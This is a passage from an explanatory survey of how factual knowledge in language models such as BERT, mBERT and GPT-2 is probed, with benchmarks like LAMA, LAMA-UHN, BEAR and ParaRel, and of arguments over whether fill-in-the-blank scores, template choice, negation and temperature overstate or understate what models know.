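They used the method to test mBERT in 53 languages. They translated the templates with Google Translate and took the translated names from Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph. On average, 43% of the English facts were available in each language. Many answers had more than one token. For example, "Hamburg" is one token in mBERT, but the French "Hambourg" is two. For such names, they put several masks in the sentence and averaged the log-probabilities of the name's tokens.

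For answers of more than one token, mean P@1 was 0.17 with typed querying and 0.03 with open queries. An open query with two blanks considers every possible pair of tokens, including pairs that don't form a word, while a typed query considers only real names from the data. The gain therefore has several causes, including the smaller number of candidates, so it doesn't measure the share of facts stored in mBERT that open queries failed to retrieve.

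BERT-base scored 38.5% with typed querying on the English versions of T-REx and Google-RE combined. In Petroni and colleagues' study, it scored 31.1% on T-REx and 9.8% on Google-RE with open queries. The two sets of facts weren't identical, but the gain is much smaller than the gain for multi-token answers. This comparison is also more useful for LAMA, whose answers are all single tokens for BERT.

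A list of named candidates excludes answers of the wrong type, but mBERT's choice among the remaining answers can still depend on the language of the question. When Kassner and colleagues asked it in English where various things were created, its most common answer was Japan. When they asked about the same facts in Italian, German and Dutch, its most common answers were Italy, Germany and the Netherlands, respectively. A majority vote across languages partly cancelled out this bias and raised mBERT's score on the English facts from 35.0% to 41.1%. In 32 of the 53 languages, though, its score was below 60% of its English score on the same facts.

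*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) describes typed and untyped querying as the two main ways to extract facts from a model. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (2024) objects to typed querying because limiting the candidates to the right type makes the problem easier for the model and may skew the results, and because few datasets record types reliably. It instead uses every entity in the dataset as a candidate. This excludes most ordinary words, but the model still has to work out whether the sentence needs a person, a place or something else.

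### BEAR

Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, wanted a test that worked for both masked and causal models and for answers of any length. LAMA requires each answer to be a single token, so which facts qualify depends heavily on the tokenizer. Averaged over relations, RoBERTa-base splits the answers to 63% of LAMA's facts into multiple tokens, so a tester would have to discard those facts.

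In Wiland and colleagues' illustration, the question is the capital of Uganda, and the model gives the four candidate sentences these log-probabilities:

| Sentence ending | Log-probability | Share after restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala | −6.2 | 65% |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 | 26% |
| Thimphu | −8.4 | 7% |
| Buenos Aires | −9.8 | 2% |

The model passes if the true sentence scores highest. For a causal model, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the sentence's tokens. For a masked model, BEAR substitutes the pseudo-log-likelihood, which is computed by masking the tokens in turn. BEAR uses only the ranking of the scores. The last column gives the shares obtained by applying the restriction formula to the sentence probabilities. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* uses such shares to measure confidence and finds that most models are overconfident.

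To choose the facts in BEAR, Wiland and colleagues narrowed 234 Wikidata relations to 60. They dropped relations whose answers change over time, such as where a person lives, and relations for which Wikidata often omits some right answers. They removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as the Apple Watch in a question about manufacturers. They also excluded subjects and answers whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, because LAMA contains many obscure facts that are unlikely to appear in training text other than encyclopedias.

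The result is 7,731 items, each with one right answer and three alternative templates. In 46 relations, several subjects share each answer. These relations have between 5 and 25 candidates, about 23 on average, and each candidate is the right answer equally often within its relation. In the other 14 relations, each answer belongs to one subject, and the model chooses among up to 60 candidates. Random guessing would score 5.1% on the first group, 1.7% on the second and 4.7% overall.

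The table gives accuracy in percent for selected models. The second column of figures comes from *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, which adds newer models and uses five templates per relation instead of three.

| Model | Type | Wiland and colleagues, 2024 | *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | masked | 18.4 | 18.1 |
| BERT-large | masked | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | masked | 16.4 | 16.0 |
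| RoBERTa-large | masked | 21.5 | 21.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | masked, multilingual | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| ModernBERT-base | masked | – | 16.8 |
| ModernBERT-large | masked | – | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 (137 million parameters) | causal | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million) | causal | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion) | causal | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 7B | causal | 63.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | causal | 66.9 | – |
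| Llama 3.1 8B | causal | – | 62.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | causal | – | 51.0 |
| Random guessing | | 4.7 | 4.7 |

All the masked models do better than chance, but none gets a quarter of the items right. ModernBERT-large scores less than one point above RoBERTa-large, which is five years older, and ModernBERT-base scores below BERT-base. The changes that made ModernBERT better at practical tasks did little to improve its recall of the kind of facts BEAR tests.

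The best causal models score far higher than the best masked models, but they are also far larger. Wiland and colleagues find that masked models do slightly better among models of about the same size. For example, RoBERTa-large scores 2.5 points higher than GPT-2 medium, and both have 355 million parameters. The researchers suggest that reading the text on both sides of a word may help a model learn facts.

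Training text is another possible explanation and looks like the stronger one. *From Data to Knowledge* reports BEAR scores for causal models trained from scratch on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. A GPT-2 with 355 million parameters scored 30.4%, while the original GPT-2 of the same size, which was not trained on Wikipedia, scored 19.0%. This 11-point gap is much wider than the gap between masked and causal models of similar size. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so its small lead over GPT-2 is weak evidence about how masked and causal training compare.

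The same experiments give some reason to trust BEAR as a measure of learning. The researchers counted how many sentences in the training text contained both the subject and the answer of each fact. The models chose correctly 79% to 89% of the time when there were at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26% to 33% of the time on the other facts. Scores that came mostly from luck should not depend so strongly on the training text.

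The wording of the question still matters when the model chooses from a list of candidates. BERT-base's accuracy on one relation about capitals fell by about 80% when Wiland and colleagues replaced "The capital of [X] is [Y]" with a sentence about the seat of government. Some countries have their government outside the capital, but too few to explain the drop. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a BEAR fact as learned only if the right answer ranks first among the candidates under all three templates. By this rule, GPT-2 medium gets 10.1%, about half its average score across templates.

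### Does the tester give away the answer?

A list of candidates makes the test easier by removing rival answers, but it gives the model no new information about Dante or Uganda. The obvious objection to all these tests is that the model only has to recognise the right answer on the list. The exam-style prompts in *Lost in the Prompt Order* do include the options. In typed querying, the prompt leaves them out, so the model fills the blank exactly as it would in an open query, and the tester applies the list afterwards. BEAR puts each candidate in a separate sentence, with no sign that the others exist.

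The list also contains wrong answers, and a model without the relevant knowledge should be no more likely to choose the right one than a wrong one. In one of Talmor and colleagues' tests, the model is given the ages of two people and must choose whether the first is "younger" or "older". RoBERTa-large chose correctly 98% of the time, but BERT-large scored 50%, which is chance level, even though the right word was always on its list.

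A known chance level is the main safeguard, but it works only if the answers are balanced. In LAMA's relation between places and continents, 72% of the answers are "Antarctica" because the data include many small Antarctic islands. A forced choice among seven continents has a chance level of 14%, yet a model that always chose Antarctica would score 72%. If every continent were the answer equally often, that model would score only 14%.

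Cao and colleagues tested how balance affects open queries. They built a dataset with LAMA's 41 relations in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. BERT-large's P@1 fell from 30.4% to 16.5% because the model kept giving popular answers, which were now right less often. On average, its five most common predictions for a relation still covered 52% of the items, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8%. BEAR is balanced for the same reason, so a model that gives one fixed answer per relation scores no better than random guessing.

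With balanced answers, one can also estimate how many facts a model knows by subtracting the lucky guesses. *CLADE* (2026) uses the formula

$$k = \frac{\text{acc} - c}{1 - c}$$

where acc is the accuracy, c is the chance level and k is the estimated share of facts that the model knows. A small causal model picked the right disease for a drug from five options 25.1% of the time. Chance was 20%, so k is only 6.4%. The number of options makes a large difference. A model that gets 60% right knows an estimated 20% of the facts if there are two options, but 58% if there are 25. For ModernBERT-large on BEAR, the correction lowers 22.0% to about 18%.

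The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random, but real models make educated guesses. *From Data to Knowledge* fits a curve relating accuracy to the number of times a fact appears in the training text. At zero appearances, the curve predicts an accuracy of about 12%, well above BEAR's chance level of 4.7%. Part of the difference may come from statements of the facts that the paper's matching program missed, but related facts can also help a model guess. The paper's best model got 34.4% of BEAR right. The corrected score is 31% with random guessing as the baseline and about 25% with the 12% figure. Randomly chosen wrong options also inflate scores, according to *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*.

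Sindlinger and colleagues' rule makes lucky guesses much rarer. Random guessing would put the right answer first under all three templates for only 0.04% of the facts. But a model that gave the same answer for every fact in a relation would also give it under all three templates, so it would still score 4.7%. One of their models, trained on 5.6 billion tokens of mostly non-encyclopedic text, scored 3.6%, which is 90 times the random score but lower than the fixed-answer score.

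A model can also start getting a forced-choice item right without learning anything about it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on a full body of text and the other on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts. The second model sometimes got items right that the first got wrong. For example, removing the sentences about Warsaw also made "Warsaw" a weaker candidate for other countries, so "Prague" could outrank it for the Czech Republic.

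## The case that fill-in-the-blank scores overstate knowledge

A model can fill a blank with the right word without having learned the fact. In *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019), BERT-base correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The paper compares this to a quiz contestant who gives the same two answers and scores 50%, but seems to have guessed from the name both times. For three other French-speaking actors, Orane Demazis, Sylvia Lopez and Annick Alane, BERT-base answered Albanian, Spanish and English.

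The answer about Marais counts as knowledge under Petroni and colleagues' definition, which ignores how a model arrives at its prediction. Sceptics object that such an answer depends on something other than the fact, such as a revealing name, a popular answer or a familiar phrase, so the model should fail without that cue. Most of their experiments change the question and check whether the model still answers correctly. In related work, *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) traces models' predictions to statistics of their training text.

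### Names that reveal the answer

Poerner and colleagues made a harder version of LAMA, called LAMA-UHN for "unhelpful names", by deleting questions that could be answered from the subject's name. Their first filter deletes any question whose answer appears inside that name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by [MASK]". It removed 12% of all questions, but 81% of those about manufacturers.

The second filter checks whether BERT can guess the answer from a person's name. For Jean Marais, it gives BERT the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]." and then the same sentence with "Marais". If "French" is among the top three predictions for either name, the filter deletes the question. It removed 58% of the questions about native languages and 56% of those about nationality.

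The table shows P@1 in percent for open queries on Google-RE and T-REx combined. For the last column, Poerner and colleagues replaced the subject's name with a single vector learned from Wikipedia, so BERT could not use the spelling of the name.

| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base with names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| After the first filter | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
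| After both filters (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

The filters probably didn't just remove the easiest facts. The version of BERT that couldn't read the names lost only 0.9 points, so the remaining questions were not much harder in general. The second filter does use BERT's own associations, but most of the fall in ordinary BERT-base's score came from the first, which doesn't depend on any model's predictions.

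The problem remains when the model chooses from a list of candidates. With typed querying, Kassner and colleagues found that BERT-base fell from 38.5% on LAMA to 29.0% on LAMA-UHN, and the multilingual mBERT also lost about nine points. This makes sense because the list of languages still includes "Italian" when the question is about Daniel Ceccaldi.

In the most damaging comparison, Zhong and colleagues found that BERT-base with hand-written templates scored lower on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN than a baseline that always gives each relation's most common answer (21.8% against 23.8%). On the full T-REx set, BERT-base scored higher than the baseline (31.1% against 22.0%). The two methods get different facts right, though, since a fixed answer is rarely correct for capitals.

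BEAR also leaves out revealing names. Wiland and colleagues report that BERT-base does very well on LAMA's facts about manufacturers but much worse on BEAR's.

Still, a model can learn a fact that the subject's name also suggests, such as that Jean Marais spoke French. LAMA-UHN may therefore leave out some facts that BERT had learned, but each right answer is better evidence of knowledge.

*BERT-kNN* (2020) goes further and concludes that BERT's knowledge is mainly guessing. Adding a search of Wikipedia to BERT-base raised its LAMA score by about ten points and its LAMA-UHN score by more. BERT had been trained on Wikipedia, so these gains are good evidence that it failed to retain many facts from its training data, but they don't show that its correct answers were guesses.

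### Templates that favour common answers

Some answers, such as "Antarctica" for continents, are so common in LAMA that a model can score well by preferring them. In the facts that Zhong and colleagues used to tune templates, "French" is the answer to 60% of the questions about native languages.

Cao and colleagues, whose balanced dataset nearly halved BERT-large's score, traced this preference to the templates. They hid the subject as well as the answer, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and recorded the predictions for the second blank. Without a subject, these predictions reflect only the template. They compared these predictions with how often BERT-large gave each answer on the balanced dataset when the subject was included. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. A model that knew all the facts would give every answer equally often on this dataset, whatever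 the template favoured.

In what Cao and colleagues call "guided guessing," the template largely determines which answers are likely, and the subject has a moderate influence. The subject matters more in a minority of relations, mainly because it indicates what type of answer is needed.

One remedy is to measure how much the subject changes the prediction. In an invented example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 12% both when the subject is hidden and when it is Dante, while "Florence" rises from 0.5% to 6%. "Paris" ranks first in an ordinary test, but adding Dante's name left its probability unchanged and made "Florence" twelve times as likely. Youssef and colleagues describe several related methods. One makes all the possible answers equally probable when there is no subject. Another compares the right answer's probability in a template for the right relation with its probability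 in a template for a wrong one.

### Adding "not"

If a model predicts "bird" for "A robin is a [MASK]" because it has learned what a robin is, adding "not" should change the prediction. Ettinger's NEG-88 test checks this. Its main part combines 18 nouns with category words, such as "bird" and "tree", in 72 simple sentences. The model passes if it gives the true word a higher probability than the false one. The true word is "bird" in "A robin is a [MASK]" and "tree" in "A robin is not a [MASK]".

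Both sizes of BERT passed 100% of the affirmative items and 0% of the negated ones. For "A robin is not a [MASK]", BERT-large's top five predictions were robin, bird, penguin, man and fly. The perfect affirmative score is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that had learned only which words go together, such as "robin" and "bird", would get the same two scores.

But BERT could score 0% even if it had learned that robins are birds. It is trained to predict what people write, and people rarely have a reason to write that a robin is not a tree. People can also ignore "not" in their first reactions. The test items come from a 1983 experiment that measured the brain's electrical response to the last word of each sentence. About 400 milliseconds after that word, the response indicated that participants found "bird" more expected than "tree" even in the negated sentences, though they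 presumably knew that robins aren't trees.

BERT did better on a supplementary set of sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very [MASK]", with "easy" and "difficult" as the choices.

| Sentences | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, affirmative | 100 | 100 |
| Simple, negated | 0 | 0 |
| More natural, affirmative | 62.5 | 75 |
| More natural, negated | 87.5 | 100 |
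| Less natural, affirmative | 75 | 75 |
| Less natural, negated | 0 | 0 |

The 100% score on natural negated sentences is the main evidence that BERT doesn't ignore "not", but it is weak evidence. The supplement has only 16 items, and the percentages suggest that each figure is based on about eight comparisons. Ettinger thinks BERT most likely did well because such statements are more common in the training text. For the sentence about smokers, BERT-large's top four predictions were "effective", "easy", "attractive" and "difficult", so it ranked the contradictory answers "easy" and "difficult" close together.

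Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They added "not" or a similar word to LAMA's templates and questions, producing 42,867 negated sentences. BERT-large's first prediction for "Birds can [MASK]" was "fly", with a probability of about 61%. Its first prediction for "Birds cannot [MASK]" was also "fly", with a probability of about 74%.

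Adding "not" left BERT-large's first prediction unchanged in 45% of cases across the many-to-one relations in T-REx, 54% across the many-to-many relations, and 23% for capitals. Some of the changes were sensible. BERT-large predicted Toyota as the owner of Lexus, but Ferrari, Fiat and BMW for "Lexus is not owned by [MASK]". For sentences like "The capital of France is not [MASK]", its top predictions were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which are more likely continuations than the name of a city.

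Kassner and Schütze also found that the full rankings for a sentence and its negation were usually very similar. For comparison, they kept the template and changed the subject, for example from Einstein to Newton. In most groups of facts, changing the subject altered the ranking more than adding "not" did. This supports the claim that negation has little effect on BERT's predictions. It also shows that the predictions depend on the subject, which a pure preference for common answers would not explain.

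Another reply is that BERT can learn negation from labelled examples. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT-base model from scratch on an artificial text with equal numbers of sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". The model recalled about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but completed only about 20% of the unseen ones correctly. After they trained it further to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every unseen sentence correctly.

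So nothing in BERT's design prevents it from handling "not". But the experiment used an artificial world with 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, so it doesn't show that BERT can separate true from false statements about real birds or capitals. It also doesn't show that "not" was the original difficulty, because before the further training the model did as badly on unseen sentences without "not" as on those with it.

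### Misleading words before the question

Kassner and Schütze also tested how easily a stray word could displace a right answer. They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a wrong word and a question mark in front of each. With "Talk? Birds can [MASK]", BERT-large gave "talk" a probability of about 82% and "fly" about 8%.

They chose the misleading words in three ways. Some were random, as in "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in [MASK]". Others were right answers to different questions about the same relation. The hardest were wrong answers that BERT-large had already ranked highly for the same question. In a final version, they put 20 short neutral sentences, such as "Good to know.", between one of these hard words and the question. The table shows what percentage of its right answers BERT-large lost.

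| Facts | Random word | Answer to another question | Highly ranked wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals (T-REx one-to-one) | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx many-to-one | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx many-to-many | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Birthplaces (Google-RE) | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| ConceptNet | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

BERT-large kept about 70% of its right answers about capitals even with the hardest words, but almost none of its right answers about birthplaces. This fits the other evidence that BERT has learned many capitals but often guesses where people were born.

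A model can lose an answer and still have the knowledge behind it. In ordinary text, a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again, so training a model to predict text rewards repeating it. A one-word question in front of a statement is also odd, and people would probably ignore it. Kassner and Schütze give a more natural example, in which BERT completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of [MASK]" with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

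BERT can also score higher by using nearby words. Cao and colleagues put a paragraph from a search system before each LAMA question, which raised BERT-large's P@1 from 30.4% to 41.4%. The score rose from 34.8% to 64.1% when the paragraph contained the answer and fell from 25.4% to 23.3% when it didn't. When they hid the answer wherever it appeared in the paragraphs, the overall score was 35.7%, and the remaining gain came mainly from paragraphs in which BERT could work out the hidden word. A score with supporting text therefore mostly measures reading, even if the test was designed to measure recall.

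### The same fact in other words

Someone who knows which channel first showed the series *Homeland* should give the same answer to "Homeland premiered on [MASK]" and "Homeland originally aired on [MASK]". *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether language models do this, using ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. The researchers took templates from LAMA, earlier paraphrase collections and Wikipedia sentences, and wrote others themselves. In a check of 156 pairs, annotators agreed that 95.5% were paraphrases.

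The models choose only among the answers listed for each relation, which makes the test easier. The table gives percentages averaged over relations, and the last row shows the result of always giving each relation's most common answer. ALBERT is another masked language model of the period.

| Model | Right with LAMA's wording | Right with at least one wording | Right with every wording | Same answer to two wordings |
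|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 63.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 65.7 | 29.5 | 61.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 60.1 | 22.5 | 56.3 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 58.8 | 23.8 | 52.1 |
| Most common answer | 23.1 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 100 |

These results can support either side. BERT-large gets about two thirds of the facts right if one successful wording is enough, but fewer than a third if every wording must succeed. By the stricter standard, it scores only six points higher than the fixed answer, and RoBERTa-large scores slightly lower.

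The "at least one" score can overstate knowledge because it gives the model several tries at each fact. With nine independent random guesses among ten candidates, a model would be right at least once 61% of the time. BERT's answers to paraphrases aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, but some of the rise from 48.1% to 65.7% is probably luck. Even with nearly nine templates per relation on average, BERT-large got a third of the facts wrong with every template, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models don't store much of T-REx.

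The "every wording" score can understate knowledge, since a single awkward template can disqualify a fact. BERT-large gave the same answer to two wordings 65% of the time for facts it got right at least once, compared with 48% for the rest. If its right answers were all luck, that gap would probably be small.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which studies large language models, uses separate terms for the two standards. A model has *encoded* a fact if it can produce the fact in any context, including the original text cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it can still answer when the question is reworded or asked in the other direction. This distinction resolves part of the dispute about BERT. The argument that LAMA gives a lower bound is about what a model has encoded, whereas the sceptics usually mean knowledge that a user could rely on.

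BERT's score on capitals, its best relation so far, also depends on the wording. BERT-base's score dropped by about 80% on BEAR's seat-of-government template. Wiland and colleagues found no such drop for the Llama 2 models, which are causal and much larger. They suspect that BERT's training data, mainly Wikipedia, contained too few styles of writing. BERT-base seems to have learned many capitals, but mostly in connection with the word "capital".

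### Natural sentences

A tester can hide a word in an existing sentence instead of writing a better template. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* tests 16 masked models on the same facts in both forms. For the singer Tan Jiexi's year of birth, the template is "Tan Jiexi (born [MASK])". The natural sentence hides the year in a statement that Tan Jiexi was born on December 2 of that year in Shenzhen, China, and is a Chinese singer-songwriter. The table shows how often the right answer ranked first among all the answers in the dataset.

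| Facts | Models | Template | Natural sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Average of 16 | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Google-RE | BERT-large | 11% | 27% |
| T-REx | Average of 16 | 11% | 21% |
| T-REx | BERT-large | 30% | 56% |

The paper concludes that natural sentences raise the lower bound on what models know, compared with templates. It also finds that models repeat the same few answers more often with templates, which fits Cao and colleagues' account of guided guessing. Part of BERT's low score on LAMA may therefore come from the test's stiff, repetitive wording.

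But scores on natural sentences can overstate what a model knows. The sentence about Tan Jiexi shows that the blank must be a year, and other sentences may contain clues to the answer itself. The Google-RE and T-REx sentences also come from Wikipedia, so BERT may have been trained on many of them with the answer in place. A model that has memorised a sentence has encoded the fact in it, but may be unable to use that fact elsewhere. The paper's separate biomedical test avoids memorised sentences by using abstracts that appeared after the models were trained. Average scores were 12% for genes and 18% for chemicals, but no templates cover the same facts, so there is no way to tell how much the wording helped.

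### Does better wording correct the score or inflate it?

Defenders of fill-in-the-blank tests say that poor templates make the scores too low. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tests masked and causal models with many prompts per fact, and finds that the models hold more knowledge than even the best single template reveals. Sceptics reply that searching for better templates makes the scores too high, because the search finds wordings that favour the most common answers.

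Cao and colleagues give examples of hand-written templates and of higher-scoring ones that an earlier team had mined from text.

| Relation | Hand-written template | P@1 | Mined template | P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of work | X used to work in Y | 11.0 | X was born in Y | 40.3 |
| Citizenship | X is Y citizen | 0.0 | X returned to Y | 43.6 |
| Kind of thing | X is a Y | 30.2 | X is a small Y | 52.6 |

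The first row is strong evidence for the sceptics. People often work somewhere other than their birthplace, so "was born in" should be a worse template for finding where someone worked, yet it scored almost four times as high. To explain this, Cao and colleagues hid the subject and compared the answers favoured under each template with the right answers in LAMA. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For place of work, it was 19.1 with the hand-written template and 2.2 with the mined one, "was born in". The mined template happens to favour the cities that are most often the right answers.

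The second row supports both sides. LAMA expects the name of a country, here "Norway", but "Jens Evensen is [MASK] citizen" calls for an adjective such as "Norwegian". BERT-base answered "Danish", which is wrong, but "Norwegian" would also have been marked wrong. The 0% score is therefore almost no evidence of what BERT has learned. The 43.6% isn't reliable either, because people return to countries where they aren't citizens, and the new template also matches the common answers much better.

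Zhong and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Tuned templates can exploit patterns in the tuning facts. For example, anything with "football" in its name is likely to be a member of FIFA. The researchers therefore trained three simple or randomly initialised models on the tuning facts. They called a LAMA fact "easy" if any of these models got it right and "hard" if none did. The table shows BERT-base's P@1 for each group.

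| Template | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points over the hand-written templates on the easy facts, which a model could predict without BERT's training, but only two points on the hard ones. Weighted by the number of facts, the easy facts account for about five sixths of its gain. One of its templates, for the position a person held, made BERT-base answer "bishop" to every question in the relation. The search had rules against templates that contained proper nouns or right answers, but they didn't prevent this.

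OptiPrompt also gained most on the easy facts, but its score on the hard ones rose from 24.3% to 33.0%. This is the best evidence here that better prompts can draw out knowledge that hand-written templates miss. With OptiPrompt, BERT correctly answered that the politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo, while the hand-written and mined templates both led it to the common answer, London. Zhong and colleagues caution that other patterns in the tuning facts might still explain some of these successes. BERT may also have learned some of the easy facts from its training text, so its correct answers on those aren't necessarily guesses.

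The claim that scores overstate knowledge therefore looks well founded for AutoPrompt and partly so for OptiPrompt. The hand-written score of 31.1% is harder to interpret because helpful names and common answers raise it, while mismatches like "Norway" and "Norwegian" lower it. A single question can show both problems. Snowdon is a mountain in Wales, and LAMA expects "Europe" as its continent. With the hand-written template, "Snowdon is located in [MASK]", BERT-base answered "Wales", which is true but counts as wrong. With AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, it answered "Antarctica".

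## Why a word's rank and its probability can disagree

P@k and picking the top candidate from a list both depend only on the order in which a model ranks words. That order shows which of two words the model prefers, but not how strongly, or whether either word is at all likely. The table gives BERT-large's top five answers to three of LAMA's questions, as Petroni and colleagues report them. Each cell has the log-probability, then the probability, which is e raised to the log-probability.

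| Rank | The official language of Mauritius is [MASK] | Hamburg Airport is named after [MASK] | Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English: −0.6, 0.55 | Hess: −7.0, 0.0009 | Rome: −1.8, 0.17 |
| 2 | French: −0.9, 0.41 | Hermann: −7.1, 0.0008 | Florence: −1.8, 0.17 |
| 3 | Arabic: −6.2, 0.002 | Schmidt: −7.1, 0.0008 | Naples: −1.9, 0.15 |
| 4 | Tamil: −6.7, 0.001 | Hamburg: −7.5, 0.0006 | Milan: −2.4, 0.09 |
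| 5 | Malayalam: −7.0, 0.0009 | Ludwig: −7.5, 0.0006 | Bologna: −2.5, 0.08 |

"French" is about 450 times (e^6.1) as probable for Mauritius as "Hess" is for Hamburg Airport, although "French" ranks second and "Hess" ranks first. Even "Malayalam", which ranks fifth for Mauritius, is as probable as "Hess".

The difference comes from how far each sentence narrows the choice. "English" and "French" together get about 96% of the probability for Mauritius, while the five words listed for Hamburg Airport get less than 0.4%. No word that LAMA ranks got more than 0.09% there, so BERT-large must have spread its probability over a thousand words or more, unless much of it went to tokens outside LAMA's shared vocabulary. A word's probability can also be low because several near-synonyms split the total.

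The expected answer, "Hamburg", ranks fourth, so P@5 counts it as correct even though its probability is only 0.06%. That is more than ten times what a uniform distribution over the vocabulary would give it, but it is not a confident answer. Conversely, P@1 counts the question about Conti as an error, although "Rome" is at most about 11% more probable than the expected "Florence", even allowing for rounding.

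P@1 also doesn't show how narrowly a correct answer ranked first. "English" counts as correct for Mauritius although it is only 1.35 times as probable as "French". For the place where the composer Adolphe Adam died, BERT-large gave "Paris" 61% and "London" 3%, a ratio of about 20, yet P@1 gives "Paris" the same score as "English".

### Temperature

One can change a model's probabilities drastically without changing any rank. The method is to divide every score by the same positive number, the *temperature* T, before applying the softmax:

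$$p_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{v} e^{s(v)/T}}$$

At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The table applies three temperatures to 6, 4, 3, 2 and 0, the invented scores used earlier for "The capital of France is [MASK]".

| Token | Rank in vocabulary | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.979 | 0.829 | 0.563 |
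| Lyon | 2 | 0.018 | 0.112 | 0.207 |
| here | 3 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.126 |
| London | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 0.076 |
| the | 5 | 0.000006 | 0.002 | 0.028 |
| Entropy | | 0.11 | 0.61 | 1.21 |

*Entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one word has all the probability, and its maximum for five words is 1.61, when all five are equally probable. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that entropy never falls as the temperature rises. At very high temperatures all the words become almost equally probable, and as the temperature approaches zero the top word's probability approaches 1.

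A tester who has only the probabilities can still do this by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total. Unlike restricting the model to a list of candidates, this changes the ratios between the words' probabilities. "Paris" is 55 times as probable as "London" at T = 1, about 7 times at T = 2, and about 3,000 times at T = 0.5.

So two models could get the same P@k on every LAMA item even if one usually gave its first choice a probability of 98% and the other 56%, and more ranking data would not reveal this difference.

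Changing the temperature preserves the order of words competing for the same blank, but it can reverse a comparison between words in two different sentences. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of "Hess" rises towards 1 because it tops its list, while that of "French" falls towards 0 because "English" outranks it. At a low enough temperature, "Hess" is therefore more probable than "French". The figure of 450 holds at T = 1, which is the natural setting because BERT's training loss was computed from probabilities at that temperature. Still, a result that depends on the temperature is less robust than one that doesn't.

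### Two tests of preference

Ettinger measured both the direction and the size of BERT's preferences, using sentences from studies of how people's brains respond to words.

CPRAG-34 is the set with the lipstick item. In each item, one wrong ending comes from the same category as the expected word ("mascara") and the other from a more distant category ("bracelet"). On average, 74% of people supplied the expected word and fewer than 1% supplied either of the wrong ones. Their brain responses within the first half second distinguished less sharply between the endings and showed some expectation of "mascara". The test checks whether BERT also favors any word of roughly the right kind.

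The final sentence is deliberately vague, so the model has to use the one before it. When Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, BERT-large's P@1 fell from 35% to 17%, and cutting the second sentence down to the two words before the blank had about the same effect. BERT-large still got some items right because a single word, such as "touchdown" for "football", was enough to identify the answer. Without such a word, its predictions could be badly wrong. For a story in which a car is stuck in a snow-covered driveway and a father hands his son a [MASK], its top five were "note", "letter", "gun", "blanket" and "newspaper".

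ROLE-88, the set with the waitress and the customer, contains 88 sentences in pairs that differ only in which noun does the action. The test compares the probability of one verb between the two sentences in each pair.

Ettinger first counted how often BERT gave the good completion the higher probability, and then counted only the cases where the gap was larger than .01. The table shows the results in percent.

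| Test | Model | Expected word in top five | Prefers the good completion | Prefers it by more than .01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPRAG-34 | BERT-base | 52.9 | 73.5 | 44.1 |
| CPRAG-34 | BERT-large | 52.9 | 79.4 | 58.8 |
| ROLE-88 | BERT-base | 27.3 | 75.0 | 31.8 |
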